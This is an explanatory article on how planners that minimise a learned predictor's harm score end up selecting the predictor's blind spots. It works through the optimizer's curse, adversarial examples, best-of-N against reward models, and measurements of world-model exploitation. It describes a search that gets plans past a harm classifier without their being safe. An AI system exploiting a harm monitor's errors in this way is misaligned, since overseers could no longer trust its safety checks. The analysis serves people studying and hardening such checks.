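# Planning against learned harm and constraint predictors: how the search finds the predictor's blind spots

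## What does it mean to plan against a learned predictor of harm?

Many automated systems plan by generating possible courses of action, estimating how each would turn out, and carrying out one with a good estimate. When a bad outcome could injure someone or break something, part of that estimate concerns harm. Engineers can sometimes write this part as a rule, such as a minimum distance from walls. Often no adequate rule exists, so they train a model on examples of harmful and harmless outcomes. Such a model is a learned predictor of harm, and like any learned model, it makes mistakes.

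A procedure that searches for plans with low predicted harm will find both safe plans and dangerous ones that the predictor mistakenly scores as safe. It cannot distinguish between them because it uses only the predictor's score. This problem occurs in robotics, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), and language models whose text passes through a harm classifier, a predictor of how likely an output is to be harmful.

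### A delivery robot and its collision predictor

Food-delivery robots already drive on city sidewalks. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes trips of a couple of miles past pedestrians, parked scooters and abandoned furniture. Its robot learns from human demonstrations and corrections, using 300 hours of driving that operators recorded with a fleet of 281 machines. A company could use similar records to train a collision predictor. Following *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), it could cut every past drive into short stretches, pair the camera image at the start of each stretch with the commands that followed, and label the pair by whether the robot hit something.

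The trained network takes in the current camera image and a candidate route, meaning a sequence of speed and steering commands. It outputs an estimated probability of collision, which is the predicted cost ĉ(a) of route a. In this example, the true cost c(a) is 1 if the robot collides when it drives the route and 0 if it doesn't. The planner is any procedure that proposes routes and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Many systems also set a threshold, say 0.05, and treat any route that scores below it as safe. A route that scores below the threshold but ends in a collision is a false negative.

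A blind spot is a region of routes where the predictor gives false negatives systematically, from a shared cause, rather than by chance. Glass could plausibly create one. In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) point out that depth cameras often leave gaps in their data when they face a reflective surface. A solid surface can therefore resemble an opening. To counter this, they trained their small drone's predictor on artificial obstacles with narrow holes. If the delivery company took no such precaution, and its human operators always steered around closed glass doors, its records would contain almost no collisions with glass. A route straight through a glass door might then score 0.001.

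### Filter, penalty and training signal

Robots commonly use the predictor in one of three ways. As a filter, it removes routes that score too high, and the planner chooses among the rest by another criterion, such as travel time. In the drone built by Nguyen and colleagues, a network scores 64 action sequences, and the planner discards every sequence whose cost exceeds that of the safest one by more than a set margin. It then chooses the remaining sequence that points most nearly toward the goal. Because the threshold is relative to the safest candidate, at least one sequence always passes, even when every option is bad. *DevGRU* (2026), a more recent navigation system, uses its collision classifier as a trigger. When the collision probability computed from the current depth image is high enough, the system corrects the route ahead.

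A penalty combines task reward and predicted harm into a single score. The planner maximizes R(a) − λ·ĉ(a), where R(a) is the task reward, ĉ(a) is the predicted harm, and the weight λ sets how much a collision counts. Kahn and colleagues use the equivalent form for costs, adding the task cost to the predicted collision probability times a collision cost. The collision cost grows with the square of the speed, so a slow collision adds little to the total.

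Suppose the delivery robot measures reward in minutes saved and counts a collision as 60 minutes lost. A shortcut that saves 3 minutes with a predicted collision score of 0.04 carries a penalty of 2.4 minutes, so the robot takes it. Nguyen and colleagues object to combined scores because the reward for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalty for collisions. This problem comes from the weighting and would arise even with a perfect predictor. With the glass door, the predictor itself is wrong. Its score of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.06 minutes when the correct penalty would be 60, and no sensible choice of λ repairs an error that large.

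The predictor can also be used to train a policy, a network that maps the camera image directly to commands. The policy proposes commands, the predictor scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights toward commands with better scores. Safe reinforcement learning often treats this as a constrained decision process, in which the policy maximizes reward while keeping expected harm within a set limit. Even if the company removed the predictor from the robot after training, the effects of any predictor errors that had shaped the policy would remain in its weights.

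### How planners search

The simplest planner draws n candidate trajectories at random and keeps the best. Kahn and colleagues instead use a fixed list of 190 straight-line trajectories for a small quadrotor and one of 49 curved trajectories for a toy-sized car. The robot executes only the first command of the best trajectory, takes a new image and plans again. Replanning limits how far the robot can follow a bad plan, though a single bad command can still cause harm.

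The cross-entropy method samples more heavily from the parts of the space that score well. It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences, samples from it, keeps the best tenth, refits the distribution to those and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a version that samples 300 sequences each round and refits to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After 30 rounds, the planner has scored 9,000 sequences. It returns the mean of the final distribution, which may not be a sequence it sampled.

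If the predictor is a neural network, the planner can compute how ĉ changes with each speed and steering command. Gradient descent on actions starts from a route and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction that lowers ĉ, a ← a − η∇ĉ(a), where η sets the step size. It needs to score far fewer routes than random sampling does, because each step uses the predictor's gradient.

With policy training, the search happens before the policy is used. A trained policy may produce its command in one pass, without comparing candidates, but thousands or millions of training steps have already selected for commands that score well. For all four methods, search size means how many candidates, rounds, gradient steps or training steps the planner uses.

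### What an adversarial example is

The vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from the study of image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a different, chosen label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were so slight that people could hardly see them. They called the altered images adversarial examples and described the networks as having "intrinsic blind spots".

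A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single step was often enough to fool a classifier. The method computes whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it. In the paper's best-known illustration, the classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, while a human viewer notices no difference.

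Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that has n input values and weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε·m·n. Each shift is negligible, but n is in the hundreds of thousands for a photograph, and all the shifts push the output in the same direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. In one of their tests, a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on adversarial versions of them.

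Small changes to the input can flip a network's output even without poor training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that for a broad class of untrained image networks with random weights, one gradient step flips the output with probability at least 0.95. Relative to the size of the input, the required change shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of input values. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not settle whether a trained collision predictor has the same weakness, but it suggests that the weakness comes partly from how such networks combine many inputs.

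An adversarial example can start from something other than a normal picture. Tian and colleagues optimized a mosaic of colored blocks until a classifier labeled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, though nothing in the mosaic looks like a cat. This broader sense of the term carries over to planning: an adversarial example is an input, found by optimization, on which a learned model is confidently wrong.

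### The planner as an attacker without intent

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and planning against a learned predictor use closely related formulas. To push an image x toward a target label t, the attacker computes x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t)), where L is the classifier's loss for that label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent. If a route a replaces the image and "safe" replaces the target label, the usual loss for a collision predictor is −log(1 − ĉ(a)), where ĉ(a) is the predicted probability of collision. This loss falls exactly when ĉ(a) falls, so the attacker's step toward "safe" and the planner's step toward low predicted cost move every command in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it.

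A planner that lowers predicted harm thus runs the same search as an attacker who wants a harmful plan to pass as safe, even if nobody intends it to. The company wants deliveries without collisions, and the software contains no instruction to deceive the predictor.

The outcomes can still differ, because the attacker starts from an input whose true label is known and keeps that label unchanged, while a planner has no such restriction. The predicted harm of a route a is ĉ(a) = c(a) + e(a), where c(a) is the true harm and e(a) is the predictor's error. The search can lower this sum by finding a route that is less harmful or one where the predictor underestimates the harm. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails when executed, and genuine if it succeeds as predicted. A search can produce either kind, and which is more likely depends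 on how many good plans exist, how large the errors are and how hard the planner searches.

When the predictor is used as a filter, the pressure on it comes from the planner's goal. The planner may never try to lower ĉ(a). It looks for the fastest route that passes the filter, so false negatives are a serious problem if they are fast. The glass door is an example, because a closed door that scores as an opening is also a shortcut.

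### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Engineers normally judge a predictor on a test set, which is data of the same kind as the training data but held back from training. The drone's collision network did well by this standard. Nguyen and colleagues report 98.15% accuracy on held-back data, and the network caught 97.4% of the collisions. But they gathered the data by flying random sequences of speeds and steering angles in simulation, whereas in flight the drone executes the sequence that passes the filter and points best toward the goal.

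A predictor can be much less accurate on the routes a planner selects than on its test data. Suppose the delivery company tests its predictor on 10,000 past drives, 100 of which ended in a collision, and the predictor misses only three collisions, all at glass doors. That is an excellent result. The robot then comes to a crowded corner beside a glass-fronted arcade. The routes that avoid the closed glass door wind between pedestrians and score between 0.02 and 0.2, while the routes through the door score 0.001. Any planner that minimizes the score will pick the door every time the robot comes to that corner. The test result was correct, but only as an average over drives that nobody had selected for their scores.

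An image classifier can be much less accurate on inputs chosen to fool it than on randomly altered ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were barely readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. They suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, but said they did not know how often such inputs occur. If they are right, a larger test set of the same kind would help little.

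A good test score can also mislead for reasons other than selection. Kahn and colleagues warn that high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of how a network will behave on data from elsewhere, and the drone experiments support this. In a simulated space with familiar obstacles and exact speed readings, a basic planner that ignored the network's uncertainty completed all 20 runs without a collision, so choosing among 64 fixed sequences caused no visible harm there. With unfamiliar obstacles and a speed reading that was 1 meter per second too low, the same planner crashed in all 20. The new surroundings and bad sensing contributed to those crashes, along with any effect of selection. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to keep the surroundings and sensors fixed and vary only how hard the planner searches.

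## Why does picking the best-scoring plan pick out the predictor's mistakes?

Suppose a company keeps the robot's surroundings and sensors fixed and gives it a predictor whose errors average out to zero. The predictor overestimates the harm of some plans and underestimates the harm of others. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm will still, on average, end up with one that does more harm than predicted, because choosing the lowest prediction favors plans whose harm is underestimated as well as plans whose true harm is low.

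*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. If an executive always chooses the project with the highest estimated value, the chosen projects will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the analysts' estimates are unbiased. This tendency is called the optimizer's curse.

### The minimum of noisy estimates

As before, the predicted cost of plan i is its true cost plus an error, ĉᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ, but the error is now zero on average. A trained network gives the same plan the same score every time, so the average is across the networks the company could have trained on different samples of past drives.

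The lowest estimate in a set can't be higher than the estimate of any particular plan in the set, including the plan that is truly cheapest. On average, the estimate of that cheapest plan equals its true cost. It follows that

E[min ĉᵢ] ≤ min cᵢ.

Every plan has a true cost of at least min cᵢ, including the one the planner picks, so the picked plan's true cost is, on average, at least as high as its estimate. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or on whether they are independent. The two averages are equal only if the errors never change which plan ranks first.

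Reinforcement learning researchers found the same problem well before it had this name. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) studied Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and repeatedly takes the highest estimate. They assumed the estimates' errors were spread evenly between −ε and +ε. With n equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or ε/3 for two actions and 2ε/3 for five.

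Q-learning also builds each new estimate on earlier maxima, so errors can accumulate. In a simulated robot task, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no sequence of actions could earn more than 1. An algorithm that repeatedly takes the lowest cost estimate tends to underestimate cost. Researchers have since measured this underestimation in cost critics, the networks that estimate future cost in safe reinforcement learning.

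### A hundred plans that all cost too much

Picking the best-scoring plan can quickly defeat a safety limit. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10 and the limit is 6, so no plan is acceptable and the robot should stay where it is. Suppose also that the predictor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 2 and independent across plans.

A random plan wrongly passes only if its error is below −4, which is two standard deviations below the mean and happens 2.3% of the time. Among 100 plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0228)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The expected lowest estimate falls from about 6.9 for 10 plans to 5.0 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000.

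The lowest estimate falls more and more slowly as the search grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on selecting language-model responses, relies on a classical result for this: the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is never more than √(2 ln N), and approaches that value when N is very large. But even a slow decline is enough to bring the lowest estimate below a fixed limit.

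All the plans in this example are equally bad, so the search does not make the chosen plan any worse. The damage comes from the robot setting out at all. If the true costs differ, a larger search also finds better plans. Suppose the true costs are normally distributed around 10 with standard deviation 2, the same spread as the errors. The best-scoring plan of 100 then has an average estimate of 2.9 and an average true cost of 6.5. With 1,000 plans, the estimate falls to 0.8 and the true cost to 5.4. Searching harder gives the robot better plans but also more misleading estimates of them. With errors like these, extra search doesn't raise the true cost of the chosen plan on average. It can do so only if the errors are unusually large, or biased, in some rare group of plans.

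Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, which reduce the noise in each score, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, the winning rewrite's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

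Hu and Tang also separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each. A shared error moves every score by the same amount and can't change the ranking, so only the specific part affects which plan the planner picks. If three-quarters of the error variance in the worked example were shared, the expected lowest estimate of 100 plans would be 7.5 instead of 5.0. Thrun and Schwartz warned that the errors of real networks are usually dependent and that the effect is hard to quantify. Two routes that differ by a few centimeters probably have almost the same error, so a planner that scores 9,000 similar routes may be selecting from far fewer than 9,000 independent errors.

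### A filter that stops 99% of harmful plans

The second example uses the predictor, a harm classifier, as a filter, and the planner picks the plan with the highest reward among those that pass. One candidate in 100 is harmful. The classifier misses 1% of the harmful candidates and passes 90% of the harmless ones. Harmful plans tend to have higher rewards. Rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 3 for harmful plans and 0 for harmless ones. The candidates are independent, and the classifier's misses don't depend on the reward.

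Of all candidates, 0.01% are harmful and pass, while 89.1% are harmless and pass. A random accepted plan is therefore harmful about 0.011% of the time, or once in about 9,000. Engineers who sampled accepted plans at random to check the filter would probably be satisfied. The plan with the highest reward is much more likely to be harmful:

| Candidates | Harmful plans that pass, on average | Chance that the best accepted plan is harmful | Same chance if the classifier misses only 0.1% |
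|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 19% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 58% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 92% | 30% |

The classifier is as good in the last row as in the first, but the planner is picking from a different part of the reward distribution. About 1% of accepted plans with a reward of 3 are harmful. The share rises to 17% at a reward of 4 and to more than half above roughly 4.5. Harmless plans almost never score that high, so a search large enough to find such rewards finds them mostly among the few harmful plans the classifier missed.

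A tenfold better classifier helps a great deal at any given search size, but it does not remove the trend. A company that improves its classifier while also giving its planner more computing power may see little net gain. The example may also understate the problem, because real misses might well be concentrated among the high-reward plans, as with the shortcut through the glass door.

### Errors that do not average out

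Random errors are fairly easy to reduce. Suppose the company trains four predictors with independent errors and averages their scores. In the example with the limit of 6, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 1, so a plan now needs an error of four standard deviations to pass. The chance that any of 100 plans passes wrongly drops from about 90% to 0.3%.

Scoring the winning plan again with a predictor that played no part in choosing it also helps. Hu and Tang did something similar by testing the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

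A blind spot is different because every network's error has the same cause. Every sample of the delivery company's drives lacks collisions with glass, so four networks trained on four samples could all score the glass door at 0.001, which would make their average 0.001 too. A fifth network kept back as a check would also score the door low. Sampling more routes only gives the planner more chances to find the door.

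Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this can happen with methods that look careful. They study the common practice of fitting a model to past decisions, using it to choose better ones, and then using a model again to estimate the improvement. In one of their examples, which resembles the glass door, an agency sends refugees to one of two places, A or B, and has sent nearly everyone to B. Only a personal characteristic affects whether someone finds work, and the place makes no difference.

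The agency's records can't show whether the characteristic matters in both places or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that favors small coefficients, attributes part of the effect to both places and the rest to B alone. The model is then accurate for B but underestimates how much the characteristic matters in A, so people with a low value appear to have better prospects in A than they do. An optimizer that uses this model sends them all to A and reports an improvement that doesn't exist. Fresh data collected in the same way gives nearly the same model, so a second model trained on separate records predicts the same false improvement.

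The example is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues also built a simulation on the scale of the real problem, with 43 locations and refugee characteristics that follow published statistics. They designed it so that no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual method still estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% estimated in published studies of refugee matching. The method can therefore produce estimates of that size when there are no gains, though this doesn't prove that the published gains were false. One of the original research teams has since developed estimates that avoid the problem.

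### Why a low average error is not enough

A small blind spot hardly affects a test score, as the three missed collisions at glass doors showed. Bastani and colleagues give a simple, extreme example in which the outcome depends on a single setting t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at t₀, just below 1, then drops to zero at t = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, using unlimited data spread evenly over all settings.

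With t₀ = 0.99 and a maximum outcome of 1, the fitted line has a mean squared error of about 0.003, so it is very accurate on average. But the line keeps rising up to t = 1, so the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Moving t₀ closer to 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small, but the true outcome at the optimizer's choice is still 0. More data wouldn't help, because the analyst already has an unlimited amount and a straight line can't represent the drop.

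Bastani and colleagues also give a general formula for the bias in a policy's estimated value. When the evaluation model comes from separate data, the bias equals the model's average error over the decisions the policy makes. A test set measures the average size of the error over the decisions in the historical data. The two can differ by any amount if the policy often makes decisions that are rare in that data. Even so, of 55 *Management Science* papers they reviewed, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model, and 25 of those justified this by citing the model's accuracy.

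The size of the search also enters the mathematics. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. They compare the true reward of that response with what a good policy would achieve, and call the shortfall regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that

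regret ≤ C/N + √(N·ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses, and C measures how rarely the language model produces the responses that the good policy favors. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows with N. A planner can keep it small by limiting the search, at the price of a larger first term.

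A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on a group of responses that the language model produces once in N tries on average, where it is off by Δ. The mean squared error is then Δ²/N, so if that error is at most ε², Δ can be as large as √(N·ε²). A sample of N responses contains at least one such response about 63% of the time, and best-of-N will pick it if the error raises its score enough. For example, a predictor with a root-mean-square error of only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be completely wrong about one response in 10,000.

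Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow this way in some worst cases, though many reward models will spread their errors more evenly. They also observed the pattern in practice on a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model first improved accuracy and then lowered it, while the predicted reward kept rising.

### Correcting the estimates with a prior

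Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy based on Bayes' rule. The decision maker should treat each estimate as uncertain evidence, combine it with a prior (a probability distribution for the true values before any plan has a score), and choose by the result. If the true costs are normal around μ with standard deviation τ, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected cost is

μ + w(ĉ − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

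The correction pulls every estimate toward the average, more strongly when the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. If the prior and the error model are both right, the correction works however many plans the search considers. Each corrected estimate is the plan's expected true score given its predicted score, so choosing a plan by its predicted score introduces no further bias.

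In the example where every plan costs 10, a company that knew this would set τ = 0, so every corrected cost would be 10 and the robot would stay where it is. Suppose the company wrongly assumes that true costs vary with a standard deviation of 2. Then w is one-half, and a plan meets the limit of 6 only if its raw estimate is below 2. The chance that at least one plan does so is about 0.003% for a single plan, about 3% for 1,000 plans and 96% for 100,000, so a correction based on the mistaken prior only delays the failure until the search is larger.

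When all the errors have the same spread, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan but with a lower estimate of its value. The lower estimate matters if it has to be checked against a limit. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exactly right. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60, but each of those boxes actually holds 45. Someone who takes the size of the errors into account will choose the box labeled 50.

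To make the correction, the company therefore needs to know where the predictor is unreliable. For the glass door, it would have to assign a large error to a score of 0.001, which the network gives to every clear opening. If it knew that such scores were unreliable near glass, it could fix the predictor directly. A correction that assumes the same error everywhere would shrink the scores of the door and the truly open routes by the same rule, so the door would remain first.

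Choosing the prior is also difficult in less extreme cases. Several readers of the essay raised this point, and one objected that the correction had only been shown to work when all the options were equally good. Companies that run thousands of online experiments can estimate a prior from plenty of past results, yet Mudd and four coauthors (2025) still designed a correction for such experiments that is less sensitive to the choice of prior.

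Hu and Tang's results show that a correction with reasonably good inputs can make estimates more accurate without improving the choices based on them. With 16 questions, the winning rewrite's measured lead was too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinking it reduced the error to 0.6 points. But when they used a Bayesian rule, with a prior from a pilot run, to decide which rewrites to keep, the final instructions were no better than those from keeping whatever scored best.

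### When the effect is small

The curse is weak when the planner compares few plans or when the best plan is clearly better than the rest. In a published correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and if they are 3 apart it is 0.07, because the best option is then chosen 98% of the time. Thrun and Schwartz expected the same contrast between a robot crossing open ground, which has many routes of nearly equal merit, and a game player, who often has only a few good moves.

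With a learned model, choosing from more candidates does not always make the result worse. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports tests that used a learned simulator to pick the best of several control policies for simulated walking and running bodies. When the number of policies rose from 8 to 32, the average loss from picking the wrong one rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on the walking task. On the running task, the loss was about 0.001 with 8 policies and slightly lower with 32, a difference well within chance. All the comparisons reused the same trained policies and the same simulator, so the figures describe those two tasks rather than walking and running in general.

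The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs and whether it overstates or understates harm. A predictor can be badly wrong about routes that the planner never considers, or rejects for other reasons, without causing damage. Overstating harm is also fairly safe, because the planner avoids the affected plans. The robot may become slow or overcautious, but the company will probably notice when it refuses to cross an empty square. Understating harm makes the planner more likely to choose the affected plans, and the error may go unnoticed until something breaks.

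When the predictor serves as a filter, how often the chosen plan is harmful also depends strongly on whether harmful plans earn more reward than harmless ones. In the example with the harm classifier, harmful plans had an average reward of 3. If their average were 1, the best accepted plan among 100,000 would be harmful about 0.5% of the time instead of 58%. If it were 0, the same as for harmless plans, the rate would stay at 0.011% however many candidates the planner compared. If harmful plans earned less than harmless ones, a larger search would make harm rarer.

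## Does longer planning make plans worse when the model is learned?

Longer planning can make plans worse when the model is learned, and on some tasks it makes them much worse. Tian and colleagues measured this by varying only the length of the search and executing the planner's current plan at each stage. They worked in simulation, where a failed plan does no damage and the scene can be reset to the same starting position. Their learned models are world models, networks that predict the outcome of a sequence of actions. The planner computes the predicted cost from that outcome.

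### A reactor plan that worked only in the model

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues had described the problem years earlier in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They trained a network to predict measurements such as pressure and flow, using about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour as quickly as possible. It chose valve settings for 300 time steps, or 900 numbers in all, and improved them with 10,000 gradient steps.

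The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When the team ran it in the simulator, the reactor deviated from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit. (The limit is 3,000 kilopascals in the paper's appendix. The 300 in the main text is presumably a misprint, since the target pressure was 2,850.) Boney and colleagues called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", the network that predicts outcomes. They added that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to run into this problem.

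Their remedy penalizes unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network g, a denoising autoencoder, on short stretches x of past measurements and valve settings. Training adds random noise to each stretch, and the network learns to remove it. The best possible denoiser satisfies

g(x) = x + σ²∇log p(x),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p(x) is the density of the noisy training data around x. The network therefore shifts an unfamiliar stretch toward familiar data and leaves a typical one almost unchanged. The planner maximizes the predicted reward minus α·Σ‖g(x) − x‖², where α sets how much unfamiliarity counts. With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than under the hand-designed controller that had produced the training data.

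The penalty mattered more in tasks with more controls. In the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, which has one motor, the planner found no errors to exploit and the penalty made no noticeable difference. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, gradient planning failed completely without the penalty and worked well with it. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans and refits its sampling distribution to the best ones instead of following gradients, depended less on the penalty, but the penalty still raised its average reward from 10,955 to 12,967, with wide variation between runs. A planner that avoids unfamiliar plans also explores less, and the agents stopped improving after about ten episodes.

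The autoencoder is a learned model too, so a planner might exploit its errors. The team expected this not to happen, because the network learns the slope of the log density directly. Later that year, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, called the penalty inaccurate for planners that compare plans without gradients, since the denoising error doesn't measure density. For example, the slope can be zero in a sparse gap between two clusters of familiar data, so the penalty can vanish where data are scarce. They replaced the autoencoder with a network that estimates the density itself, up to a constant. On Half-cheetah, this raised the average reward only from 12,967 to 13,052.

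### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues tested world models that other teams had trained and released. Two of them, DINO-WM and LeWM, turn a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that state changes. They make one prediction per block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The predicted cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of a goal image. The planner was the cross-entropy method with its usual 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. After each round, the team executed the current plan in the simulator from the starting position and computed its true cost, which is the distance from the latent state of the final simulator image to that of the goal image.

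On the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the plans' success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the median true cost rose after round 11. Ordinary random errors don't make plans worse on average, so the rise in true cost suggests unusually large or systematic errors in some group of plans.

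The other tasks showed smaller declines. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 after 30 rounds. On TwoRoom, another door task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Picking the best round in hindsight overstates its success rate, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. When the team used separate problems to choose the stopping round, success was 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, but only 0.77 on TwoRoom, the same as after all 30 rounds. The decline on TwoRoom may therefore be due to chance, but the decline on Wall is far too large to be.

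The team also executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall to check whether differences in predicted cost were real. At round 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

Gradient-based planners show a similar divergence. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and reset it to the same state before each test. Over 720 states, the distance to the current subgoal after execution fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps. Further steps changed it little, to 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap between predicted and actual distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

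Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could still rank plans. At each of 300 states, they executed eight recorded action sequences from the training data and eight plans from separate gradient searches. The rank correlation between predicted and true distance was 0.41 for the recorded sequences and −0.03 for the optimized plans. Among the optimized plans, the model ranked the best of the eight first 12% of the time, about as often as a random pick would. Part of the drop could come from the optimized plans being more alike in quality. The search still found better plans, since the optimized plan that the model ranked first ended closer to the subgoal than the recorded sequence it ranked first (24.3 against 30.1).

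### What the Wall plans exploited

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position for each action, and the failing plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. The model's validation loss looked normal, as one would expect if the validation data had the same wrong labels.

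To confirm the cause, the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions and planned with it as before. Success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82. On a subset of 50 problems, fine-tuning on the corrected labels gave 0.84, while the same fine-tuning on the original labels gave only 0.42, so the gain came from the correction and not the extra training. The model's error was a blind spot like the glass door. The steepest decline in the study came from a repairable mistake in the data, so other world models may degrade less. But the planner found plans that depended on the mistake within 30 rounds, without being given any information about it.

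### The adversarial rate

The success rate after the full search doesn't show whether the planner never found a working plan or found one and dropped it. Tian and colleagues therefore define the adversarial rate as the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, counting only problems that the plan from at least one round solves.

The measurements cover thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The third world model is JEPA-WM, and the second planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages its sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost. The remaining tasks involve a jointed arm (Reacher), a T-shaped block (PushT) and a maze (PointMaze).

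| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, of those solved at some round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
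| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

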